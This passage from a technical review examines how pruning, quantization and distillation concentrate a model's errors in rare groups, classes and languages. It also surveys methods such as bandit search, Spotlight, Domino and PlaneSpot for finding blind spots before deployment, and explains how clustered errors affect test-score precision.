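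| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Curvature | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Upper limit on extra loss | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| Probability of the right answer before pruning | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| After a move that harms the rare group | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| After the opposite move | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The harmful move makes every answer in the rare group wrong, but it raises the average loss by less than 0.004 because small gains across the common group offset most of the harm.

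Moving the weights the opposite way helps the rare group, so a large gradient shows only that a group's loss is more sensitive to weight changes, which could raise or lower it. The rare group's loss rises more on average because of the curvature term, which adds about 0.03 to the rare group's loss and 0.002 to the common group's, whichever way the weights move.

After the harmful move, the model's confidence in its wrong answers is only 0.52, so pruning has produced a group of errors in this example but not a blind spot.

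The theory's approximation holds for small changes to the weights, so it may not hold when pruning removes most of them. The proof that smaller groups have longer gradients also covers only two groups. With three or more, the gradients still have to cancel, but a small group could have a short one.

Tran and colleagues' main experiment agrees with the theory. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, then removed its smallest weights. Accuracy on white faces, 42% of the data, held steady and even rose at high pruning rates. It fell sharply for the group labelled "Others", which made up 7% of the data and which the unpruned network already classified poorly.

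### Retraining for equal losses

The proposed remedy adds a constraint to training that every group's loss should equal the overall loss. Training penalises differences between the two and adjusts the penalties as it goes. Engineers can apply this before pruning, after it, or both. Controlling the gradients and curvatures directly would follow the theory more closely, but it takes more than ten times as long.

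They report that the remedy narrowed the gaps between groups in two large networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary pruning. The results for a small network with five layers are less encouraging. It classified ethnicity, and the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst age groups:

| Weights removed | Accuracy, no remedy | Accuracy, remedy after pruning | Gap, no remedy | Gap, remedy after pruning |
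|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 points | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 points | 16.1 points |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 points | 5.0 points |

At 90% pruning, the gap shrank by 8.4 points and overall accuracy fell by 8.7. The best group must therefore have lost at least 3.7 points and the worst gained at most 4.7, so much of the improvement may have come from making the best group worse. Without the remedy, the gap was smaller at 90% pruning than at 30%, although the theory suggests it should be larger.

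### Quantization changes answers in both directions

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with their quantized versions on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes are called **flips**. Smaller models were less stable. For example, one 4-bit method changed 12.8% of Llama 2 7B's right answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 5.0% of the 70B version's.

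The gains almost match the losses, even though a right answer has several ways to become wrong and a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the **top margin**, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probabilities, so an answer is most likely to change when the top two are close. For the 70B model, the average margin on MMLU was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones, so wrong answers changed more often.

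For Llama 2 13B, the same method changed 8.7% of right answers and 16.9% of wrong ones. Suppose a model with these rates gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. About 44 right answers become wrong, and about 85 wrong answers change. If half of those 85, about 42, become right, accuracy falls by only about 0.2 points, although about 129 answers have changed.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes reporting the share of questions that both versions get right. If both are 70% accurate, that share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

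Some flips have causes other than lower precision. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three language models on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, while 948 to 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and a similar number changed the other way. In a control with 1,200 decisions, lowering the precision of the largest model changed about 10 answers, and so did running it at the original precision with different software.

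The most detailed recent comparison is by Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*. They compressed Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several options. They tested it on synthetic questions like those in its training data and on 800 questions from public exams:

| Change to the model | Answers changed, familiar questions | Answers changed, public exams |
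|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit, in small groups of weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit, in small groups of weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Top six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

An engineer who tested only familiar questions would greatly underestimate the effect. But Laya scored close to chance on the public exams, so many of its margins there were probably small. A model that scored well on them might have changed less.

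Which layers were rounded also mattered. A standard 8-bit method changed 30% of Laya's answers, nearly all because of one type of layer. Keeping those layers at full precision reduced the figure to 2.9%.

### Are the changed answers confident errors?

If quantization flips an answer because the margin between the top two options was small, the margin will usually still be small afterwards, so the new error will have low confidence. Consistent with this, Khan and Tiwari could predict which answers would change under 4-bit rounding from the original model's margin alone, with an AUROC of 0.91. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) also cites a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that quantization disproportionately lowers confidence in the right answer on inputs where the full model already had low confidence.

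Deleting layers can be more dangerous, because it may distort the confidence scores while leaving most answers unchanged. Removing six layers changed under 1% of Laya's answers to familiar questions but raised its expected calibration error from 5.9% to 39.2%. Temperature scaling, fitted without labels, reduced the calibration error to 3.6% but did not remove any concentrated errors.

### Languages and social groups

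Some of the largest differences in how much quantization harms a model's performance are between languages. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits made its text prediction 1.35 times worse in English, 3.04 times worse in Japanese and 4.37 times worse in Arabic. The effect in French and Spanish was only slightly larger than in English.

*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.1 8B quantized to 4 bits. Its score for translation into English fell by 0.3 points for French, 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam. Languages that the original model translated badly lost the most, as Tran and colleagues' theory would predict, although it is about pruning.

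The rounding method also contributes. Many methods use a sample of text, called a calibration set (unrelated to calibrated confidence), to decide which rounding errors matter most. If the sample is in English, the method is less likely to protect weights that matter for Arabic. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) finds that the sample's language matters more for one common method, GPTQ, than for another, AWQ. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* used a separate correction for each language and recovered 70% to 83% of the loss for languages in non-Latin scripts.

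Small samples make some differences between languages hard to interpret. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that a quantized 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili but only 1.00 on questions originally written in Swahili. Judging by the percentages, each set had about 100 questions, so the larger loss is about 12 correct answers. In the same tests, some models gained three or four points in English after quantization, presumably by chance.

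Task difficulty can also matter. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that 4-bit models mostly still wrote correct code. The significant changes were on the more complex of the Python tests, where one method made the models worse and another made one of them better.

Results for social groups are mixed. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that, across all the quantized models, biased answers became unbiased about as often as unbiased answers became biased, and that most changes were in uncertain answers. But within a single model, the changes could strongly favour or harm a particular group. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization largely preserved the ranking of categories by bias, although bias concerning religion rose significantly on one test. An engineer therefore can't assume that quantization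 harms minorities, or that an average over several models describes the one in use.

### Students that copy a teacher's mistakes

In distillation, the student's target is a mixture of the true label and the teacher's probabilities:

target = (1 − α) × label + α × teacher's probabilities

Suppose α, the weight on the teacher's prediction, is 0.8, and the teacher gives a white dog a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The target for "dog" is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the target for "cat" is 0.72. A student that fits these targets will call the dog a cat, even though the label is correct. A large teacher usually gets its own training images right, so a student is more likely to pick up such errors by learning to behave like the teacher on new images than by fitting wrong targets.

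In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) measured how distillation affects the weakest classes by comparing distilled students with identical networks trained only on the labels. On ImageNet, distilling a ResNet-34 into another ResNet-34 raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered the average over the ten worst classes by 2.6. Distilling it into a ResNet-18 raised average accuracy by 0.15 points and lowered the worst-class average by 3.6. Ten classes have only 500 test images in total, so 2.6 points is 13 images, but the worst classes lost accuracy in all six combinations of teacher and student.

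To find the cause, they trained a ResNet-56 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 100 times as many images as others. They sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. This suggests that distillation passed on confident errors and added to them. However, an average can't show how many errors had high confidence or whether they fell on similar images.

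Part of this amplification may be a general effect of distillation. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves that, for linear models, distillation exaggerates gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions. The stronger bias can improve a student or harm it, so the result doesn't imply that weak classes get worse.

### When distillation does no harm

On the balanced CIFAR-100, distillation raised average accuracy by 1.9 points and worst-class accuracy by 3.3 points. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it raised worst-class accuracy from 60.3% to 64.7%. Distillation therefore does not always harm rare classes, and its effect on them seems to depend largely on whether the teacher has learned them well.

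Lukasik and colleagues used this idea in AdaAlpha, which gives each class its own α. The method tests the teacher on held-out images, relies on it less for classes where the teacher does badly, and ignores it for the worst classes. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, average accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% with labels alone, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with AdaAlpha. On ImageNet, AdaAlpha recovered most of the accuracy that distillation had lost on these classes, but still did slightly worse than training on labels alone. Most other fixes soften or filter the teacher's outputs. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that with these fixes the student is still trained to imitate the teacher.

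Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, show how closely a student can follow its teacher's strengths and weaknesses. They varied the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature gives more weight to the classes the teacher didn't choose, so the student learns more about which classes the teacher finds similar. They then counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy, relative to the overall accuracy, differed significantly between networks:

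| ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Classes that differ from an undistilled student | Classes that differ from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| Temperature 5 | 69.9% | 190 | 218 |
| Temperature 10 | 70.8% | 408 | 86 |

Chance alone would again produce about 50. At a temperature of 10, the student's pattern of strong and weak classes was therefore close to its teacher's. The counts don't show whether the weak classes gained or lost.

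Distillation can make a small network treat groups more equally if the teacher does so better than the small network would alone. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou distilled BERT into DistilBERT to detect hateful posts. For posts about different genders, they measured the gap in how often each network caught toxic posts and the gap in how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones. The larger of the two gaps was 1.6 points for the teacher, 4.8 for a student trained only on labels, and 1.3 for a student distilled at a temperature of 9. In their image experiments, temperatures of 20 or more removed this kind of benefit because they made the teacher's probabilities almost equal.

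### Comparing the routes

At similar sizes, quantization seems to change a model's predictions less than pruning does. Hooker and colleagues compare 8-bit rounding with 90% pruning, which isn't quite fair because rounding keeps a quarter of the original bits and pruning keeps about a tenth. Pruning 70% of the weights is closer in size, and it still affected 372 classes, compared with 119 or 144 for 8-bit rounding. Khan and Tiwari compared versions of Laya that took up 600 MiB. The best rounding method changed 1.5% of answers, while deleting layers changed 11.9%.

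A distilled student can differ much more from the original. Khan and Tiwari deleted 12 of Laya's layers, then used distillation to repair it. Distillation cut the share of changed answers from 44% to 9% on familiar questions, but the share on the public exams was still 45%. For blind spots, the source of the errors may matter more than their number, because rounding mostly disturbs uncertain answers, which a confidence threshold can catch, whereas a student may inherit errors that pass the threshold.

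The evidence that errors concentrate in certain classes is strongest for heavy pruning and for distillation on ImageNet. For quantization, the strongest evidence is that errors concentrate in certain languages. Hooker and colleagues also identify individual images, but they don't test whether those images are close together in any feature space. Tran and colleagues measure how near a group is to the decision boundary, but they calculate this from the output probability, so two inputs with the same value could be far apart in feature space.

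Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used a separate pre-trained network to measure how similar two inputs are, then checked whether a distilled student gave similar inputs similar predictions. Higher distillation temperatures improved this score. But the score doesn't measure whether the predictions are right, so a student that confidently labelled every white dog "cat" would do very well on it.

Clustering would be easiest to test in quantized models, because their feature vectors can usually be compared directly with the original model's. Researchers could mark the inputs that only the quantized model gets wrong, then run the shuffling test on the original model's vectors, matching inputs by the original model's margin. If the new errors still clustered, low margins alone couldn't explain them. Checking the quantized model's confidence would then show whether any of those clusters were blind spots.

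## How are blind spots found before deployment?

How testers look for blind spots depends on whether they have true labels. Without labels, a person has to check predictions one at a time and must choose which ones to check. With a labelled test set, testers already know every error in it and have to work out which errors belong to the same blind spot. When researchers planted blind spots in image networks, the best method found 88% of them in simple synthetic images but fewer than half in photographs.

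### Choosing what to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a way to search for blind spots without the model's code or training data. The tester picks a class for which false alarms are harmful, such as "cat", and keeps only the inputs that the model assigned to that class with confidence above 0.65. A person then labels a limited number of them. Each labelled input scores 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus 0.2 times the labelling cost. That cost is 1 for any image and depends on length for a text.

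The search begins by dividing these inputs into groups. An algorithm proposes descriptions, each combining simple conditions on the features. A description has a low penalty if it is brief and the inputs it covers have similar features and confidence but differ from the inputs in other groups. The algorithm repeatedly chooses the description that covers the most ungrouped inputs relative to its penalty, until every input has a group.

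Choosing which group to check next is a **multi-armed bandit** problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The search checks one input from each group, then always draws from the group with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / N_i)

where N_i is the number of checks in group i and N is the total. The square root is large for groups that the search has rarely tried.

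Suppose a search for model errors has checked ten images from group A and found eight errors, and has checked two from group B and found one. Each error earns a reward of 1, and each check subtracts 0.2, so the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The search then adds a bonus that is larger for groups it has checked less often. This brings the totals to 1.30 for A and 1.88 for B, so it checks B next. If the model gets the next two images from B right, B's total falls to 1.20, A's is 1.33, and the search returns to A.

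A group also yields fewer new errors as the search finds the ones it contains. The method therefore gives older results less weight, in proportion to how many of the group's inputs remain unchecked. If a group had 18 unchecked inputs when a result came in and has 9 now, that result counts half as much.

### Does the bandit find more errors?

The researchers tested the search on film-review sentences, a set of subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. For the Amazon reviews, they trained on electronics and tested on books. For the other datasets, they removed some kinds of example from the training data. The main results are for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The search had a budget of 20% of the eligible inputs.

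The full method came closer to the reward of an ideal search that always knows the best group than random checking, checking the least confident predictions first, or either of two ways of choosing the inputs least like the training data. In the photograph test, every dog in the training set was black, so the errors were among white and brown dogs. The method checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and white cats much less.

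The method relies on errors being concentrated in a few groups. If they were spread evenly, choosing groups carefully would do no better than choosing them at random. Entropy measures how evenly the errors are spread over the groups, and it is lower when a few groups hold most of them. For the method's groups, it was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes.

This is fair evidence that errors cluster, but the groups also differ in confidence, and even a calibrated model makes more errors at 0.7 confidence than at 0.95. Grouping by confidence alone concentrated the errors much less, so confidence probably doesn't explain the whole result.

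### The same error, fifty times

Lakkaraju and colleagues reward every error equally, so a search that finds 50 nearly identical white dogs scores as well as one that finds 50 different problems. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that this gives an incomplete picture of a classifier's limits. They instead reward a set of discovered errors, S, for how well it covers all the inputs:

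U = Σ_x c_x × (similarity of x to the nearest error in S)

where c_x is the model's confidence on input x.

For example, a dataset might contain 50 white dogs and 20 dogs in fog, all classified with confidence 0.9. Two dogs from the same group have a similarity of 0.9, and two from different groups have a similarity of 0. Finding the first white dog adds 0.9 × (1 + 49 × 0.9), or about 41. A second white dog adds only 0.09, because its similarity to the nearest known error rises from 0.9 to 1. The first dog in fog adds about 16, so after the first white dog, the search gains more by moving to the dogs in fog.

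Bansal and Weld report better results than bandit searches on four datasets, but their rule also rewards unconfident errors near confident predictions, a flaw described earlier.

Maurer and Bennette tried to keep the variety without this flaw. Their score adds ln(1 / (1 − c)) for each error found, where c is the model's confidence in that wrong answer, and subtracts the average distance from all inputs to the nearest discovered error. An error at confidence 0.65 adds about 1.0, and one at 0.99 adds 4.6. To choose the next input, they fit a separate, simple model that predicts errors from the features and confidence, and refit it after each label. They report that this consistently found more overconfident errors than the earlier searches.

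The objection to rewarding every error equally is sound, but how varied the errors should be depends on the tester's purpose. Someone who already suspects a problem with white dogs needs enough examples of them to estimate the error rate. Someone approving a model for release should probably care more about whether it has other problems.

### Shining a spotlight on the errors

With a fully labelled test set, a computer can search the whole feature space for bad regions. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, do this with a ball that moves through the model's last hidden layer and changes size. If x_i is the feature vector of input i, the ball gives it a weight of

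k_i = max(1 − τ ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre and τ controls the width. With τ = 0.25, the weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and 0 from a distance of 2 onwards. The method chooses μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

maximise Σ_i k_i ℓ_i / Σ_i k_i, subject to Σ_i k_i ≥ S

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on input i. Without the minimum size S, the ball would shrink onto the single worst input. The researchers tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data, because small balls included too few inputs to show a pattern and large ones included too many.

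The optimisation starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and takes 5,000 small steps. There is a penalty for making the ball too small, which is strict at first and loosens gradually. This lets the ball shrink around a high-error region without getting stuck on the first few errors. To find another region, the method lowers the losses of the inputs it has just highlighted and starts again.

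On a ResNet-18 that classified faces by gender, the spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On a DistilBERT model that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. Listing the reviews with the highest loss was much less useful, because nearly all of them were mislabeled.

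High loss alone does not prove a blind spot. The ImageNet spotlights included images of tools, dogs and people at work, where a model may well be unsure which of several similar labels applies. On film ratings, one spotlight highlighted predictions the model was very uncertain about. Testers looking for blind spots should therefore run the method only on confident predictions.

In chest X-rays, the researchers recognised one spotlight on images with a letter "R" at the side and another on images with very high contrast. They could not tell what the images in the other spotlights had in common, but say that a radiologist might have been able to.

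### Domino and PlaneSpot

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups images in the feature space of a separate model such as CLIP. It fits a **Gaussian mixture model**, which treats the data as overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. Unlike an ordinary mixture model, Domino's uses each image's true label and the tested model's prediction as well as the image's position, so it can separate dogs that the tested model called cats from similar dogs that it got right. CLIP learns from captioned pictures to place each picture near text that describes it, so Domino can also label each cloud with the phrase that fits it best.

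The test of Domino used 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a model did badly on a known slice of the data because the slice was rare, lacked a misleading cue the model had learned to rely on, or had many wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

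PlaneSpot, from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, uses the tested model's own features:

1. Take all the images with one true label and compute their vectors in the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each vector to two numbers with scvis, a method developed for identifying types of cell, which tries to keep similar points together.
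3. Add the model's confidence in the true label as a third number, multiplied by a chosen weight.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to these three numbers.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The ranking multiplies each cluster's error rate by its number of errors, which balances severity against size. A cluster with 9 errors in 10 images scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while one with 40 errors in 100 scores 0.4 × 40 = 16 and ranks higher.

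### Planting blind spots to see who finds them

Nobody knows all the blind spots of a model trained on real data, so researchers can't use such a model to count how many a detection method misses. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic images of coloured shapes. They trained ResNet-18 networks to say whether an image contained a square, and mislabelled every training image of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary images and almost always wrong on the mislabelled kinds.

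They made 100 such tests with one to three blind spots each, and allowed each method ten guesses. A guess counted towards a blind spot if at least 80% of the guess lay inside it, and a blind spot counted as found if those guesses together covered at least 80% of it. They repeated the experiment on photographs from the COCO dataset, with both thresholds lowered to 50%. The comparison included Barlow, an earlier method that uses a decision tree to search the features of an adversarially trained network.

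| Method | Features searched | Found in synthetic images | False guesses in synthetic images | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The tested model's own | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The tested model's own | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | An adversarially trained network's | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about five points. Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs partly because of CLIP, which probably learned from pictures more like COCO's than like coloured shapes.

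All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, and most were worse at finding narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as all zebras. Many failures occurred because a method merged two or more blind spots into one group. Performance also depended on settings that a tester would find hard to choose without already knowing the blind spots.

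The way the researchers planted the blind spots may have favoured methods that use the model's own features. To learn to label a square with a circle as "no square", a network has to distinguish those images from other squares, so its features almost necessarily isolate the blind spot. Leaving white dogs out of the training data does not train a network to represent them separately, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that natural blind spots may differ from planted ones.

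A method can also exaggerate a problem by returning only errors. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the model will appear to fail on all such photographs. Plumb and colleagues propose a test that avoids this. A person looks at a group of images and writes down what they seem to have in common, such as "zebras outside". The researchers then measure the model's accuracy on a new sample of images that fit the description. This checks both whether people can interpret the group and whether their interpretation is right.

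### Describing failures in concepts

More recent methods try to describe the failure directly. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) works with **concept bottleneck models**, which first predict properties that people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from those properties alone. If the class is wrong, changing one property at a time shows which properties affect the answer most. CB-SLICE clusters the errors by these properties and reports which properties define each cluster.

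The researchers compared methods by **Precision@10**. For each known slice, they took the best-matching group, looked at its ten most typical members, and measured the share that belonged to the slice. These are the results on one kind of concept bottleneck model:

| Dataset | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift: cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
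| MNIST-Sum: adding two handwritten digits | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Some of this advantage comes from the information CB-SLICE receives. In every dataset, the list of concepts included the properties that define the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. A tester who had those labels could measure accuracy on each background. CB-SLICE also clusters only the errors, which come disproportionately from the slices it is supposed to find.

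A method for finding blind spots is more convincing when it finds one that nobody planted. In one group of misclassified landbirds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a property that belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time in this dataset. The background alone could not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In the digit task, the method found that the model often misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2.

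Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Konforti and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 0.53 for Domino on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, while *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.00 on the same dataset. The number of groups and the choice of validation images can affect the result. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set to avoid revealing the slices.

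### Guessing the failure first

GH-ESD reverses the usual order by writing descriptions of possible failures before looking for groups. It is for object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture. A language model generates a list of difficult situations, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and adds others based on captions of the test images. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for whether a description fits it, using a softmax over the logits for "yes" and "no".

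If the description identifies a real weakness, the detector should make more errors on objects with higher scores. GH-ESD sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along them, and measures how steeply the error rate rises within each window. It keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of about 12,000 images, in which experts defined 21 kinds of detection failure. GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded". A tester may care more that GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions matched a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

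Most of the useful suggestions came from the language model's general knowledge. Descriptions it wrote from the task alone scored 0.62, those based on captions scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. Relying on that knowledge suits familiar objects such as bicycles, but it may work less well for an industrial sensor or a rare disease.

The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because Zhang and colleagues removed all stray errors by replacing the detectors' predictions with correct answers for every object outside the defined failures. A window can contain as few as five objects, so when stray errors are present, the steepest of many small windows could easily pass the threshold by chance. The researchers also tried a rank correlation with a correction for multiple tests, which did about as well on the benchmark and would probably be safer on other data.

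### Dogs, snow and military vehicles

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a method related to Domino for checking military image classifiers. They embedded each image with a version of CLIP and subtracted the average vector for its class, which should remove most of the information about the object and leave information about its surroundings. They then clustered the resulting vectors and had GPT-5 mini describe what ten images from each cluster had in common.

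On 887 photographs of dog breeds, where the classifier was 90% accurate, the method found nine clusters with recognisable themes, such as puppies, snow and dogs on furniture. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a cluster of blurred or cluttered pictures. But that cluster had only 14 images, and the classifier got four wrong where one or two errors would be expected. Chance alone would produce four or more errors in a group of that size about 4% of the time. With nine clusters, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look as unusual. About half of the errors were in the 53% of images that did not belong to any cluster.

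The method did better with strong, artificial problems. The researchers added rain, snow, motion blur or black bars to the photographs, and accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted all the images into three clusters that largely followed the type of damage, although it put rain and snow together.

Clustering frames from three videos of military vehicles in Ukraine mostly grouped them by video. The classifier was 44% accurate on the worst cluster, but almost all of that cluster's frames came from one low-quality video on which the classifier was already known to be 45% accurate. Checking accuracy by video would have revealed the same problem. The generated description of that cluster mentioned lighting and background but not the poor image quality.

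### Searching a lightweight model

None of these studies finds blind spots in a large model and then checks whether a smaller version has them too. In the tiny-regime study, the smallest plain network repeated most of the largest one's errors, so the small model probably also does poorly in regions where the large one often fails. But the small network also made many errors of its own, so the large model's blind spots would be a very incomplete list of the small one's.

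A photograph's true label doesn't depend on the model, so a tester who has already paid for labels can run the small model on the same images and repeat the search at little extra cost. The tester can also reuse descriptions such as "white dogs" or "Spanish reviews" by measuring the small model's error rate on the labeled examples that match them. If the labels came from a bandit search of the large model, however, they mostly cover images on which that model was confident, and the tester will need new labels for other images.

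A fixed confidence threshold may also leave few predictions to search. The smallest plain network often had low confidence even in correct predictions, so many of its predictions would fall below the 0.65 threshold that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. But the same threshold would exclude very few predictions from a small language model whose stated confidence is high for almost every answer.

Whether a small model's features are rich enough depends on what the tester wants to separate. If two images of dogs have the same feature vector, the model gives the same answer for both, so it is right about both or wrong about both. Among images with the same true label, even a tiny model's features are therefore enough to separate the errors from the correct answers.

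PlaneSpot clusters one true class at a time, which helps with the earlier case of a small model that gave a rare group almost the same vectors as a much larger group from another class. The region the two groups shared had too low an error rate to count as a blind spot. Clustering only the rare group's class would leave out the larger group, so the rare group would stand out as a cluster of errors.

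A small model's features may not distinguish different kinds of failure. If white dogs and dogs in fog both have features close to those of white cats, a method that uses those features will group them together, and a person may not see what they have in common. d'Eon and colleagues expect a similar problem with a bird classifier that has learned to recognise backgrounds, because its features would contain little information about the birds. They found that fairly small models, ResNet-18 and DistilBERT, can still produce groups that people recognise, but they didn't test a network as small as 22,000 parameters.

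Testers look for blind spots before deployment, so the search doesn't have to run on the phone or microcontroller. They can group the small model's errors using features from CLIP or the original large model, which may separate the dogs in fog from the white dogs. The results on COCO suggest that features from an outside model can help with everyday photographs. CLIP seems to separate objects from their surroundings less well in specialist images, such as those of military vehicles, so the large model's features may be a better choice there if it was trained on similar images.

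## What does a test score miss when errors cluster?

An overall test score counts each region in proportion to its share of the test inputs, so a model can fail almost completely in a small region with little effect on its score. Suppose white dogs make up 0.2% of the photographs that a pet camera takes, and its model gets 90% of them wrong. These errors add 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points, to the overall error rate.

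A random test of 1,000 photographs contains two white dogs on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.998^1000, or 0.135. If both appear and the model gets both wrong, the score drops by only 0.2 points, well within the test's margin of error, which is about 1.35 points either way at an overall error rate of 5%. Collecting 20 white dogs by random sampling would take about 10,000 photographs.

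The original score is accurate only for the original mix of dogs. Suppose the company starts selling the camera where white breeds are popular, and their share of the photographs rises to 5%. Errors on these breeds then contribute 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, to the overall error rate. If the model does as well as before on everything else, that rate rises from 5% to 9.1%.

### Clustered errors and clustered samples

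Errors that cluster in feature space do not make the average score less precise. Take two models with an error rate of 5%, one with scattered errors and one with most of its errors in a few regions. If a tester draws every photograph independently, each draw has a 5% chance of being an error for either model. The standard error of the measured error rate e is therefore the same for both:

SE = √(e(1 − e) / n)

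For 1,000 photographs, it is 0.69 points.

Precision does suffer when testers draw inputs in groups, such as 20 frames from each video, which the model tends to get all right or all wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a measure of this problem from survey research. The **design effect** is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have under simple random sampling. For groups of equal size m, it is approximately

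design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If r is 0, grouping doesn't reduce the effective sample size. If r is 1, all the frames in a video give the same result, so each video counts as only one independent image.

With 10,000 images in groups of 20 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The images estimate the error rate only as precisely as about 2,080 independent images would (10,000 / 4.8). At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error grows from 0.43 to 0.94 percentage points.

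Videos often differ in length, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that also works for unequal groups. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results from the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Each s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When the average is 0.95, a pair of wrong answers adds 0.9025 each time it is counted, a pair of right answers adds 0.0025, and a mixed pair subtracts 0.0475. The standard error therefore grows most when wrong answers occur in the same video.

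Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that the need to adjust comes from how researchers sample the data or assign treatments, and that correlated outcomes alone are not a sufficient reason. Errors that cluster in feature space can still interact with clustered sampling. If a video shows a white dog, the model fails on nearly every frame, which raises r.

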